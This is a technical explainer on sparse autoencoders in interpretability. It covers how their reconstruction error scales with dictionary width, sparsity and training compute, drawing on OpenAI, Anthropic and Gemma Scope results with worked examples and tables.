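# Sparse autoencoder width: scaling laws for reconstruction and their link to probing, steering and interpretability

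## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what does its width change?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a vector of numbers from inside the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network computes by breaking it into parts that people can understand. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry will correspond to one recognisable thing in the text, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence, because single neurons seldom do.

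Anyone training an SAE has to choose how many entries its dictionary will have. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 on a one-layer model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) went up to 16 million on GPT-4. Both teams found that reconstruction error falls roughly as a power law as the dictionary grows. Larger dictionaries also take more compute to train, so it matters whether lower error makes the entries more useful.

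### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 numbers. Researchers often take activation vectors from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They call the language model that supplies the vectors the subject model.

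Reading the vector one number at a time reveals little, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, in which the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations and uses more directions than the space has dimensions. A concept here is anything the subject model represents, whether or not an SAE finds it.

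*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Three arrows of length one lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each represents a concept. The reading for a concept is the dot product of its arrow with the vector being read. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so all three values are recovered exactly. But if all three concepts are present at equal strength, their arrows add up to zero, the same vector as when none are present, so the scheme works only if concepts rarely occur together.

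Small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to store five synthetic concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the networks stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A real model has thousands of dimensions, and the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so it has far more room. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over from toy networks to real ones. But if superposition holds in language models, a full list of a model's concepts may need more entries than its activation vector has, which is the reason for giving an SAE a wide dictionary.

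### Encoding and decoding

Write x for the activation vector and x̂ for the SAE's reconstruction of it. The SAE computes

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder E is a matrix with one row per dictionary entry. The decoder D has one column per entry, and each column is a direction in activation space, usually scaled to length one. The vectors b and c are learned offsets, and σ is an activation rule that sets most of z to zero. Each number in z is the amount of one column of D that goes into the sum.

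A latent is one of these hidden units together with its column of D. Many papers call it a "feature", but Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, prefer "latent" to avoid confusing what the SAE has learned with what the subject model represents. The width, n, is the number of latents. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, includes widths from 2^14 (16,384) to 2^20 (about a million) on the same layer. Researchers choose the width, so it doesn't show how many concepts the model has, and nobody knows that number. The Gemma Scope SAEs have more than 30 million latents in total, but Lieberum and colleagues expect many of them to overlap.

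Sparsity is the number of latents active on a token. Researchers write k when they fix the number and L0 when they report an average. The Qwen Team's SAEs for Qwen3-8B, released as part of *Qwen-Scope* (2026), have about 64,000 latents for a vector of 4,096 numbers, and 50 or 100 of them are active at a time. Without such a limit, an SAE could trivially copy any input perfectly with two latents per dimension, one for positive values and one for negative values.

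There are three common ways of enforcing the limit. The oldest combines a ReLU with an L1 penalty. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a constant λ times the sum of the values in z. This penalty pushes latents towards zero, but it grows with the size of each value, so the values that remain above zero come out too small. Gao and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, apart from a small term that revives unused latents. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU for SAEs. JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold, keeps values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, which can vary from token to token, unlike in TopK. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the loss on a given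 input unchanged, so ordinary training has no gradient for adjusting the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the gradient of the average loss over many inputs.

### A worked example

In a small example, the activation vector has three numbers, x = (4, 3, 2), the dictionary has five directions, and the offsets are zero. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, as it does at the start of training in Gao et al. and Lieberum et al.

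| Latent | Direction | Dot product with x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 4.8 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1.4 |
| 4 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 |
| 5 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.8 |

TopK with k = 2 keeps latents 1 and 2. The reconstruction is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (2.88, 3.84, 2). It differs from x by (1.12, −0.84, 0), and the squared length of that difference is 1.2544 + 0.7056 = 1.96.

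The size of an error of 1.96 depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers divide it by the error from always guessing the mean activation. If the mean here is zero, that guess has a squared error of 16 + 9 + 4 = 29, and the normalised error is 1.96 / 29, or about 0.068. In practice, they average both errors over many tokens before dividing. The result is also called normalised mean squared error (NMSE) or fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

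In the same example, the L1 approach increases the error by shrinking the latents it keeps. Suppose that readings below 1.5 are mostly noise. JumpReLU with thresholds of 1.5 drops latent 3 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the error stays at 0.068. A plain ReLU has no threshold, so it can drop such readings only if the encoder subtracts 1.5 from every reading. Latents 1 and 2 then shrink to 3.3 and 0.5, and the normalised error rises to 0.22 with the same two latents active.

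If we widen the dictionary by adding latent 6 with direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), then x is exactly 5 times latent 6 plus 2 times latent 2, and the error falls to zero with k still at 2. For this to work, training has to change the encoder so that latent 1 stays off, because latent 1 points in nearly the same direction as latent 6 and its dot product with x is still 4.8. The more specific latent 6 now activates on an input where the more general latent 1 used to activate. This pattern appears in real SAEs as feature splitting and feature absorption. The error falls by the same amount whether or not latent 6 matches any concept in the subject model.

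Normalised error gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more, but these may not be the directions the subject model depends on most. Delta loss measures that dependence more directly. It is the increase in the subject model's next-token prediction loss when its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstructions.

The stated width can also be misleading, because some latents stop firing during training. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE trained with countermeasures. They also cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Two SAEs may therefore differ less in their number of live latents than in their stated widths.

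### A power law with a floor

At a fixed sparsity, the usual description of how error depends on width is

L(n) = A × n^(−α) + B

L is the normalised error, and α is the width exponent. The first term is the reducible error, which shrinks as n grows. B is the floor, the error that the fit predicts will remain at any width. A, α and B all change with k, so each sparsity level has its own curve. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) writes them as A(k), α(k) and B(k).

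On logarithmic axes, a power law without a floor is a straight line with slope −α. With a floor, the line flattens as the dictionary grows, because the slope at any width is −α multiplied by the reducible share of the error, and that share falls. The invented figures below use a floor of 0.10 and α = 0.25, so each sixteenfold increase in width halves the reducible error.

| Width | Reducible part | Total error | Slope on logarithmic axes |
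|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.200 |
| 65,536 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.167 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.125 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.083 |

The first widening cuts the error by 40% and the last by 25%, as the curve flattens towards the floor of 0.10. Without that floor, each row would have half the error of the row above.

Over a short range of widths, a straight line may fit nearly as well, so the bend is easy to miss. According to *The Geometric Wall*, Gao and colleagues started from a form without a floor and added one when a richer range of widths showed the levelling-off. They report that the extra term improved their fits substantially but also puzzled them, because a large enough SAE can reconstruct anything.

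### What training rewards and what users want

In a footnote, Gao and colleagues consider the extreme case of this last point, an infinitely wide dictionary with latents pointing in every possible direction and one active latent per token. For x = (4, 3, 2), the latent that points exactly along x fires with the value √29, about 5.39, and the error is zero. Every other input also has a latent that reconstructs it exactly. This dictionary is as sparse and accurate as possible, but it explains nothing, because it only gives each direction its own label. It doesn't show which inputs have something in common, which is what an interpretability researcher wants to know.

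Real SAEs are far from this limit. A million latents come nowhere near filling a space of several thousand dimensions, so low error at that width presumably reflects some structure in the activations. But a milder version of the problem exists at every width. Gao and colleagues point out that comparing errors across widths is not quite fair, because a wider dictionary is a looser bottleneck. Some of the gain from widening comes simply from having more latents to choose from. Picking one latent out of 16,384 conveys 14 bits of information about the input, while picking one out of 1,048,576 conveys 20.

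People who use SAEs mostly want one of three things from the latents:

- Detecting a concept. The standard test is sparse probing, in which a simple classifier predicts a labelled property of the text, such as its language, from one or a few latents. High accuracy from very few latents means that the concept lines up with them, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) puts it.
- Changing behaviour. Steering means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model runs, holding the latent at a chosen value, or removing it. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, suppressing a Chinese-language latent stopped a model from slipping Chinese into an English answer.
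- Explaining the model. In automated interpretability, a language model reads passages on which a latent fires strongly and writes a short explanation. The score is how well that explanation predicts when the latent fires.

None of these appears in the training loss. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that squared error allocates the dictionary's capacity by distance in activation space and does not directly measure whether a given property can still be predicted from the reconstruction. Researchers have not agreed on a substitute. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would tell them whether an SAE was working. They tried the total information in the SAE and the data together, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, so they used a mixture of signals that included reading through latents by hand. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic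 Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends evaluating reconstruction, sparsity, the ability to tell meanings apart and downstream loss separately.

Gao and colleagues were fairly optimistic that these endpoints move together, since most of their quality measures improved with width. Google has been more cautious. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and one million latents for selected layers of Google's Gemma 3 models. In the model card for *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the developers generally recommend the 64,000 and 256,000 sizes.

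## How fast does reconstruction error fall as the dictionary widens?

For an SAE with about a million latents on GPT-4, doubling the width lowers reconstruction error by about 5%, while doubling the number of active latents from 32 to 64 lowers it by about 12%. Both figures are calculated from a formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to width and sparsity together. In later fits on text embeddings and on Google's Gemma 2 models, error also falls slowly, but the exponents differ, mainly because only some of the fits include a floor on the error.

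### How OpenAI trained the series

The formula comes from TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Gao and colleagues wanted a layer late enough to hold many concepts, but not so late that the model had specialised in predicting the next token. They fed the model 64 tokens at a time. Before training, they centred each activation vector and scaled it to length one, so every token counts equally in the error.

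A comparison across widths also depends on how long each SAE trains, because a wide dictionary needs more data than a narrow one. In one series, the team stopped each run at the lowest error it could reach within its compute budget, which led to a separate law for compute. For the width law, they kept training until the error had almost stopped falling, regardless of how much compute that took, so the law describes the best reconstruction their method can reach at each width.

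Wider dictionaries needed more tokens to converge. For a dictionary with n latents, the number of tokens rose roughly as n^0.65 on GPT-4 and as n^0.6 on GPT-2 small, a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019. A dictionary 16 times as wide on GPT-4 therefore needs about six times as many tokens. The largest learning rate that still converged fell as 1/√n. In one sweep of dictionaries with 2,048 to 65,536 latents, Gao and colleagues needed between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens, depending on the width and the learning rate. They expect the trend in tokens to break eventually, because if the token budget kept growing more slowly than the dictionary, the number of tokens that train each latent would approach zero.

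### The formula

The fit has six coefficients:

L(n, k) = exp(a + b_k ln k + b_n ln n + g ln k ln n) + exp(z + h ln k)

with a = −0.50, b_k = 0.26, b_n = −0.017, g = −0.042, z = −1.32 and h = −0.085.

This is the power law with a floor from the previous section, with all three of its parts now depending on k. The first exponential is the reducible error, A(k) × n^(−α(k)), and the second is the floor, B(k):

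- A(k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k)
- α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k
- B(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

If only one latent could be active, ln k would be zero and the width exponent would be just b_n. That is only 0.017, so widening the dictionary would barely reduce the error. Nearly all the benefit of width comes from the interaction term, g, which adds about 0.03 to the exponent each time k doubles. A plausible explanation is that a wider dictionary offers a better choice for each active latent, so it helps more when more latents are active.

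Since b_k is positive, it would by itself make the error rise with k, but the interaction term outweighs it in any dictionary with more than about 490 latents, which includes every SAE of practical interest. The last coefficient, h, lowers the floor by about 6% for each doubling of k.

| k | A(k) | Width exponent α(k) | Floor B(k) | Widening that halves the reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
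| 32 | 1.49 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 71 times |
| 64 | 1.79 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 37 times |
| 128 | 2.14 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 23 times |
| 256 | 2.56 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 16 times |

### What the formula predicts

Take k = 32 and a dictionary of 131,072 latents. Raising 131,072 to the power −0.163 gives 0.147. Multiplying by 1.49 gives a reducible error of 0.220, and adding the floor of 0.199 brings the total to 0.419. The same steps at other settings give these predictions for the normalised error:

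| Width | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| No limit (the floor) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

With 32 active latents, a million-latent SAE leaves more than a third of the variance in GPT-4's activations unexplained. Widening the SAE from 131,072 latents to a million lowers the error by 0.06. Lowering it by roughly another 0.06 requires a further 16-fold widening, to almost 17 million latents.

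Improvement is slow because the exponent is small and the error has a floor. At k = 32, each doubling of the width removes about 11% of the reducible error, so halving that error takes about 71 times the width. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) links this slow decline to extra latents going to ever rarer concepts or to finer pieces of common ones. The floor makes up 56% of the total error at a million latents and 67% at 16 million. Reducing the total to 0.25 at k = 32 would take about a billion latents, if the formula held that far.

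### Width against sparsity

Raising the number of active latents, k, from 32 to 128 in an SAE with a million latents lowers the predicted error from 0.36 to 0.28, a larger gain than widening the dictionary 16-fold at k = 32. An SAE with k = 32 would need about 76 million latents to reach 0.28. With k = 128, it would need about 76,000 latents to match the predicted error of a million latents at k = 32.

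Under the formula, the reducible error falls as k^(−0.32) when n is held at a million latents, about twice as steeply as it falls with width at k = 32. The error also falls faster with k in wider dictionaries, and the exponent on k goes from −0.23 at 131,072 latents to −0.44 at 16 million.

However, a larger k makes the SAE's description of each token much longer, which reconstruction error does not measure. Anyone explaining what the subject model does on a token has to look at 128 latents instead of 32. Specifying which 32 of a million latents are active takes about 520 bits, compared with about 650 for 32 of 16 million and about 1,840 for 128 of a million. Widening the dictionary therefore reduces error by 0.057 and adds about 130 bits per token, while raising k reduces error by 0.079 and adds about 1,320, not counting the values of the additional active latents.

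Raising k, the number of latents active per token, is the easier way to lower reconstruction error, but widening the dictionary is the better way to lower it while keeping k small. Researchers who want few active latents therefore have a reason to widen, although they then have more latents to train and label. An error figure is hard to interpret without its k, because an SAE can easily achieve a lower error than another of the same width just by using more latents per token.

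### Where the formula stops holding

The formula was fitted to one layer of one model, on inputs of 64 tokens. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in the text were harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the residual stream carries more concepts by then. Errors on much longer passages may therefore be higher than the formula predicts.

It also applies only when k is small compared with the length of the activation vector. As k approaches that length, reconstruction becomes trivial, and an SAE can do well by learning the k directions along which activations vary most and using them on nearly every token. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this on GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 numbers. In some SAEs, many latents were active on a large share of tokens, beginning around k = 256 and clearly at k = 512. At k = 512, the error also became much less sensitive to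 width. In the formula for GPT-4, the exponent rises with k without limit, so the formula would get both the direction and the size of the trend wrong in such cases.

The plot of the joint fit in Gao and colleagues covers k from 32 to 512 but seems to stop short of a million latents, so the predictions above for a million latents or more are probably extrapolations. The 16-million-latent SAE can't be used to check them. The team trained it on 40 billion tokens but ran out of compute before it converged, and left it out of the series. The predicted error of 0.30 is for a converged SAE of that size, which they never had.

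Extrapolation is risky here because a floor is hard to tell apart from a low exponent. A straight line on logarithmic axes through the formula's predictions for 16,384 and 131,072 latents at k = 32 has no floor and a slope of only 0.09. At a million latents, the line gives an error of 0.35 and the formula gives 0.36, a difference that training noise could hide. At 16 million, they give 0.27 and 0.30, and the gap keeps growing beyond that because the line continues towards zero. Estimating the exact height of the floor, and therefore the value of very wide dictionaries, requires data from the widest SAEs, which are the hardest to train to convergence.

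### Larger subject models

Gao and colleagues found that larger language models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. They trained SAEs with k = 32 on a family of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, the smallest of which used about a millionth of GPT-4's training compute. Larger models also had worse width exponents, meaning that their error fell more slowly as the dictionary widened, so the extra width they need grows as the target error falls.

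Their results on GPT-2 small fit this pattern. The exponent was about 0.26, which the GPT-4 formula reaches only when k exceeds 300. However, the two models differ in more than size, and the SAEs used activations from a layer three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small but five-sixths of the way through GPT-4.

This makes it harder to reuse a fixed dictionary size on future models, but part of the effect may come from holding k constant. A larger model has longer activation vectors and may represent more concepts on each token. If so, 32 active latents are a tighter limit for GPT-4 than for a small model, and letting k grow with the subject model might recover some of the lost exponent. The comparison can't test this because it kept k at 32 for every model.

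### The activation rule changes the slope

Gao and colleagues also compared TopK with other activation functions, at an average of 128 active latents. Error fell more steeply with width for TopK than for ReLU, so TopK's advantage grew as the dictionary widened. ReLU SAEs cannot be set to an exact sparsity, so the team interpolated between runs to compare them at the same level.

One possible cause of the gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs is that the L1 penalty shrinks the values of active latents. To test this, the team kept the same latents active on each token and recalculated only their values to minimise the error. This raised the values in ReLU SAEs on average, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them, but closed only part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from which latents the SAE activates and which directions it has learned.

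The exponent therefore depends on the SAE and its training method as well as on the subject model, which matters when comparing it with exponents from later work, some of which uses JumpReLU.

### A replication on text embeddings

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search engines can use to find texts with similar meanings. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on OpenAI embeddings of the abstracts of about 272,000 astrophysics and 153,000 computer science papers. Their dictionaries had 3,072 to 12,288 latents, and they fitted a power law without a floor for each k and each subject.

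| k | Exponent, astrophysics | Exponent, computer science |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

In computer science, the exponent rises with k at every step, as it does on GPT-4. In astrophysics, it rises up to k = 64 and then drops. That drop may be noise, because a single bad run can shift an exponent fitted to only five widths. At k = 128, the astrophysics SAE with 6,144 latents had a slightly higher error than the one with 4,608 (0.105 against 0.103).

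Fits without a floor give lower exponents, so these aren't directly comparable with those in OpenAI's formula. A fairer comparison is with the average slope of OpenAI's whole formula, including the floor, between 3,072 and 12,288 latents, which is 0.10 at k = 32, 0.12 at k = 64 and 0.14 at k = 128. Most of the exponents on embeddings are a little higher, but the two sets are close given that one comes from GPT-4's activations on single tokens and the other from embeddings of whole abstracts.

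The trade-off between width and sparsity also looks the same. On computer science abstracts, O'Neill and colleagues' autoencoder with 3,072 latents and k = 16 had a reconstruction error of 0.228. Quadrupling the width alone reduced the error to 0.190, and quadrupling k alone reduced it to 0.149.

The replication provides limited evidence about large dictionaries. Its widths span only a factor of four, too narrow a range to reveal a floor in reconstruction error. Every SAE trained for about 13,200 steps, so the widest may have been further from convergence. With batches of 1,024 abstracts, training also went through the astrophysics collection about 50 times and the computer science collection almost 90 times, whereas OpenAI could draw on billions of tokens.

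### Fits on Gemma 2

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted an extended version of OpenAI's formula to TopK SAEs on Google's open model Gemma 2 2B. To measure how well a large dictionary works when cut down to its most important latents, they added terms for the number of latents kept. When all latents are kept, their coefficients imply a width exponent that rises with k, from about 0.06 at k = 64 to 0.23 at k = 512. This increase agrees in direction with OpenAI's interaction term.

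The exponent values are weak evidence. Peter and Søgaard used only three widths between about 16,000 and 65,000, one early layer, and 50 million training tokens, a small fraction of what OpenAI's SAEs needed to converge. Rounding in the published coefficients alone could shift the exponents by about 0.05.

Their fit also shows that, for a fixed number of latents kept, the error rises with the width of the dictionary they come from. The best 16,000 latents of a 65,000-latent SAE reconstruct less well than the best 16,000 of a 32,000-latent one. Peter and Søgaard attribute this to feature splitting, which splits what one latent represents across several. On this account, a wider dictionary lowers the total error, but each of its leading latents contributes less to the reconstruction.

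*The Geometric Wall* (2026) is a much larger refit, covering 844 JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers share only two SAE widths, too few to estimate a floor, so the main fits omit the floor term. At k = 50, the exponent is within about 0.03 of the 0.181 given by OpenAI's formula for SAEs five-sixths of the way through each model, the depth OpenAI used.

The Gemma exponents are less close to OpenAI's 0.181 than they look, because OpenAI's figure describes only the reducible error, while the Gemma exponents describe the total. Total error in OpenAI's formula falls with an average slope of about 0.10 between 16,384 and 65,536 latents. Total error therefore falls faster with width on Gemma 2 than on GPT-4. This fits OpenAI's finding that smaller subject models have better exponents, although the SAEs also differ in activation rule and training.

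Adding a floor to the fit changes the Gemma exponents by far more than they differ between models. Three layers of Gemma 2 2B have SAEs of enough widths for fits with and without a floor. At k = 50, *The Geometric Wall* gives exponents between 0.12 and 0.23 without a floor and between 0.38 and 0.40 with one. An exponent of 0.39 halves the reducible error with every sixfold widening, whereas with an exponent of 0.12, halving the total error would take a widening of more than 300 times. Both kinds of fit describe much the same measured errors, but they differ on what further widening would achieve. The fit with a floor predicts that the reducible error will soon run out, while the fit without one predicts that the error will keep falling slowly however wide the dictionary gets.

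The widest SAEs are the least reliable points in the collection, although they should be the most useful for choosing between these descriptions. Google increased the training budget more slowly than the width, so its largest dictionaries are furthest from convergence. For the fits with a floor, the researchers discarded 19 of 212 combinations of layer, width and sparsity because the error rose with width or did not flatten as the formula requires. Most of those were at about 524,000 and one million latents. A converged SAE should do at least as well as a narrower one at the same k, so removing points where the error rises is defensible. But the filter also removes possible evidence against the formula, and the fitted floors then depend mainly on dictionaries of 256,000 latents or fewer.

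## How does reconstruction error fall with training compute?

Reconstruction error falls much more slowly with training compute than with width. In the compute formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, halving the reducible error takes about 3,800 times as much compute. In their width formula, it takes 71 times as many latents at k = 32. Some of this gap is expected because a wider dictionary needs more compute per training step and more steps. Much of the rest comes from the irreducible error, which is far lower in the compute formula than in the width formula.

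### When to stop training

With everything else fixed, the compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. The same compute budget can therefore train a wide dictionary for fewer steps or a narrow one for more. One approach is to try several combinations of width and steps and keep the SAE with the lowest error, even if more training would reduce that error further. Gao and colleagues call the resulting curve L(C), where C is the compute budget. The other approach is to train each width to convergence, as they did for the width law.

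In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) show why the two policies give different curves. They trained SAEs with an average of 32 active latents on a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The normalised errors below are one minus their reported explained variance.

| Latents | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens |
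|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.347 |
| 32,000 | 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.319 |
| 64,000 | 0.335 | 0.301 | 0.297 |
| 128,000 | 0.327 | 0.289 | 0.280 |

The narrowest SAE has practically converged by 640 million tokens, since doubling its training from there lowers its error by less than 0.001. The same doubling still lowers the widest SAE's error by 0.009. With further training, the widest SAE's error would settle somewhere below 0.280.

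When compute is limited, training a wider SAE on fewer tokens can give lower error than training a narrower one for longer. Training 16,000 latents on 1.28 billion tokens gives an error of 0.347, while training 32,000 on 640 million tokens takes the same compute and gives 0.320. Training 128,000 latents on 128 million tokens takes slightly less compute than either and gives 0.327, so an SAE can be too wide for this amount of compute. With four times the compute, the lowest error in the table comes from an SAE that has clearly not converged. It has 128,000 latents trained on 640 million tokens and an error of 0.289, compared with 0.297 for 64,000 latents trained on twice as many tokens.

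Short training also makes width look less useful than it is. Between 16,000 and 128,000 latents, the average slope of the fall in error with width, on logarithmic axes, is about 0.05 after 128 million training tokens and 0.10 after 1.28 billion. If the widest dictionaries in a series are trained too little, the error curve flattens even without a real floor, and researchers fitting the curve can mistake the flattening for one.

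### Anthropic's compute-optimal SAEs

Researchers had already used the compute-optimal approach to plan language model training. Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues applied it to SAEs on a four-layer language model in a 2024 post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. A month later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used it in *Scaling Monosemanticity* for SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Both teams varied the number of latents and training steps, kept settings such as the learning rate fixed, and looked for the lowest loss at each compute budget.

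For sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, the lowest loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best numbers of latents and training steps also grew approximately as power laws, with latents growing somewhat faster. Templeton and colleagues warned that this balance might change at larger compute budgets.

They gave no exponents in the text, and they left units off some of their plots because the model is proprietary. Where an axis still has a scale, a reader could estimate an exponent from the plotted line, because changing the unit of compute shifts a line on logarithmic axes without changing its slope. But the reader couldn't recover the constants needed to make a prediction for a given number of operations.

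If the best number of latents grows with compute C as C^p and the best number of steps as C^q, then p + q = 1, because compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of steps. The best number of latents grows somewhat faster, so p is somewhat above one half. With p = 0.55, for example, the best use of ten times the compute would be to train 3.5 times as many latents for 2.8 times as many steps.

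Training to convergence leads to a similar balance between latents and tokens. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed rises roughly as n^0.65, so ten times the compute allows about four times as many latents and 2.5 times as many tokens. The two policies may therefore differ more in dictionary width at a given compute budget than in how quickly width grows with compute. This comparison is loose because the two companies used different subject models and losses.

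Templeton and colleagues used their scaling analysis to choose the number of training steps for their largest SAE, which had about 34 million latents. About 65% of its latents were dead at the end of training, compared with 35% in their 4-million-latent SAE and 2% in their 1-million-latent SAE. The largest SAE was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents. The allocation rule includes dead latents in its count, so it probably overstates how many useful latents a larger compute budget yields with this training method.

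### Why Anthropic's loss is not reconstruction error

In Anthropic's work, the training loss falls as a power law. This loss is the squared error plus 5 times the L1 penalty, so it can fall through better reconstruction, smaller latent activations or both. Anthropic's exponent would therefore not be directly comparable with OpenAI's even if it were known.

The weight on the penalty also strongly affects reconstruction error. In SAEs with 131,072 latents on a four-layer model, Anthropic found that raising the weight from 2 to 10 reduced the average number of active latents from 82 to 9 and increased the normalised error from 0.10 to 0.25. Lindsey and colleagues note that losses computed with different weights are not comparable, although they saw similar trends with other weights.

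Even with a fixed L1 weight, sparsity can change while the loss barely does. Anthropic's team found cases where halving the number of latents and training for twice as long, at the same total compute, changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but reduced the number of active latents by 30%. A curve of this loss against compute therefore doesn't show how error falls at a fixed sparsity. TopK avoids this problem because k stays the same throughout a series.

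### OpenAI's compute formula

Gao and colleagues used TopK and measured reconstruction error alone. Their fit for GPT-4 is

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

Here C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The labels on the published plot's compute axis run from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth. Since C is below one, C^(−0.084) is above one and shrinks as compute grows. The coefficient 0.056 is the reducible error that would remain if training the SAE used as much compute as pretraining GPT-4.

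| Compute, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.319 | 0.41 |
| One ten-millionth | 0.217 | 0.31 |
| One hundred-thousandth | 0.147 | 0.24 |
| One thousandth | 0.100 | 0.19 |
| All of it | 0.056 | 0.15 |

Using ten times the compute removes about 18% of the reducible error. Halving the reducible error takes about 3,800 times the compute (2^(1/0.084)). The last two rows lie well beyond the labelled range, so they are only extrapolations from the formula.

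The plot labels the SAEs' widths but not k, which was probably well above 32. At a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the compute formula gives an error of 0.24. According to the width formula, a converged SAE with k = 32 would need about six billion latents to reach that error, but the plot's width labels only go up to 10 million. With k = 128, about 10 million latents would be enough, and with k = 256, fewer than 2 million.

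The compute formula also depends more on the training method than the width formula does. Batch size and gradient clipping, which limits how far a single step can move the weights, substantially changed L(C) but had little effect on the error at convergence. The best learning rate for L(C) was about four times the best rate for training to convergence. These settings affect how quickly an SAE improves, so a more efficient method could lower L(C) without changing the error that a dictionary of a given width can eventually reach.

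### The two formulas have different floors

With unlimited compute, researchers could train a dictionary of any width to convergence, so the compute and width curves should approach the same floor at the same k. In OpenAI's fits, however, the compute formula levels off at 0.09, while the width formula levels off at 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.16 for k = 512, the largest value tested. The width formula's floor would fall to 0.09 only at a k of about 360,000, far outside the range where that formula applies.

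The two formulas conflict only when extrapolated. For k = 512, the compute formula's predicted error drops below the width formula's floor at about 11% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, which is thousands of times the highest labelled budget. Both formulas can fit the measured errors well and still be wrong about the limit.

The calculation below shows that such data only weakly determine the floor. The middle row is the published compute fit. The other two rows set the floor to zero and to 0.157, the width formula's value at k = 512. Their exponents and coefficients make them match the published fit at a billionth and at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

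| Floor | Exponent | Error at one ten-millionth | Error at GPT-4's full compute | Compute that halves the reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.059 | 0.312 | 0.12 | 120,000 times |
| 0.09 | 0.084 | 0.307 | 0.15 | 3,800 times |
| 0.157 | 0.125 | 0.299 | 0.18 | 260 times |

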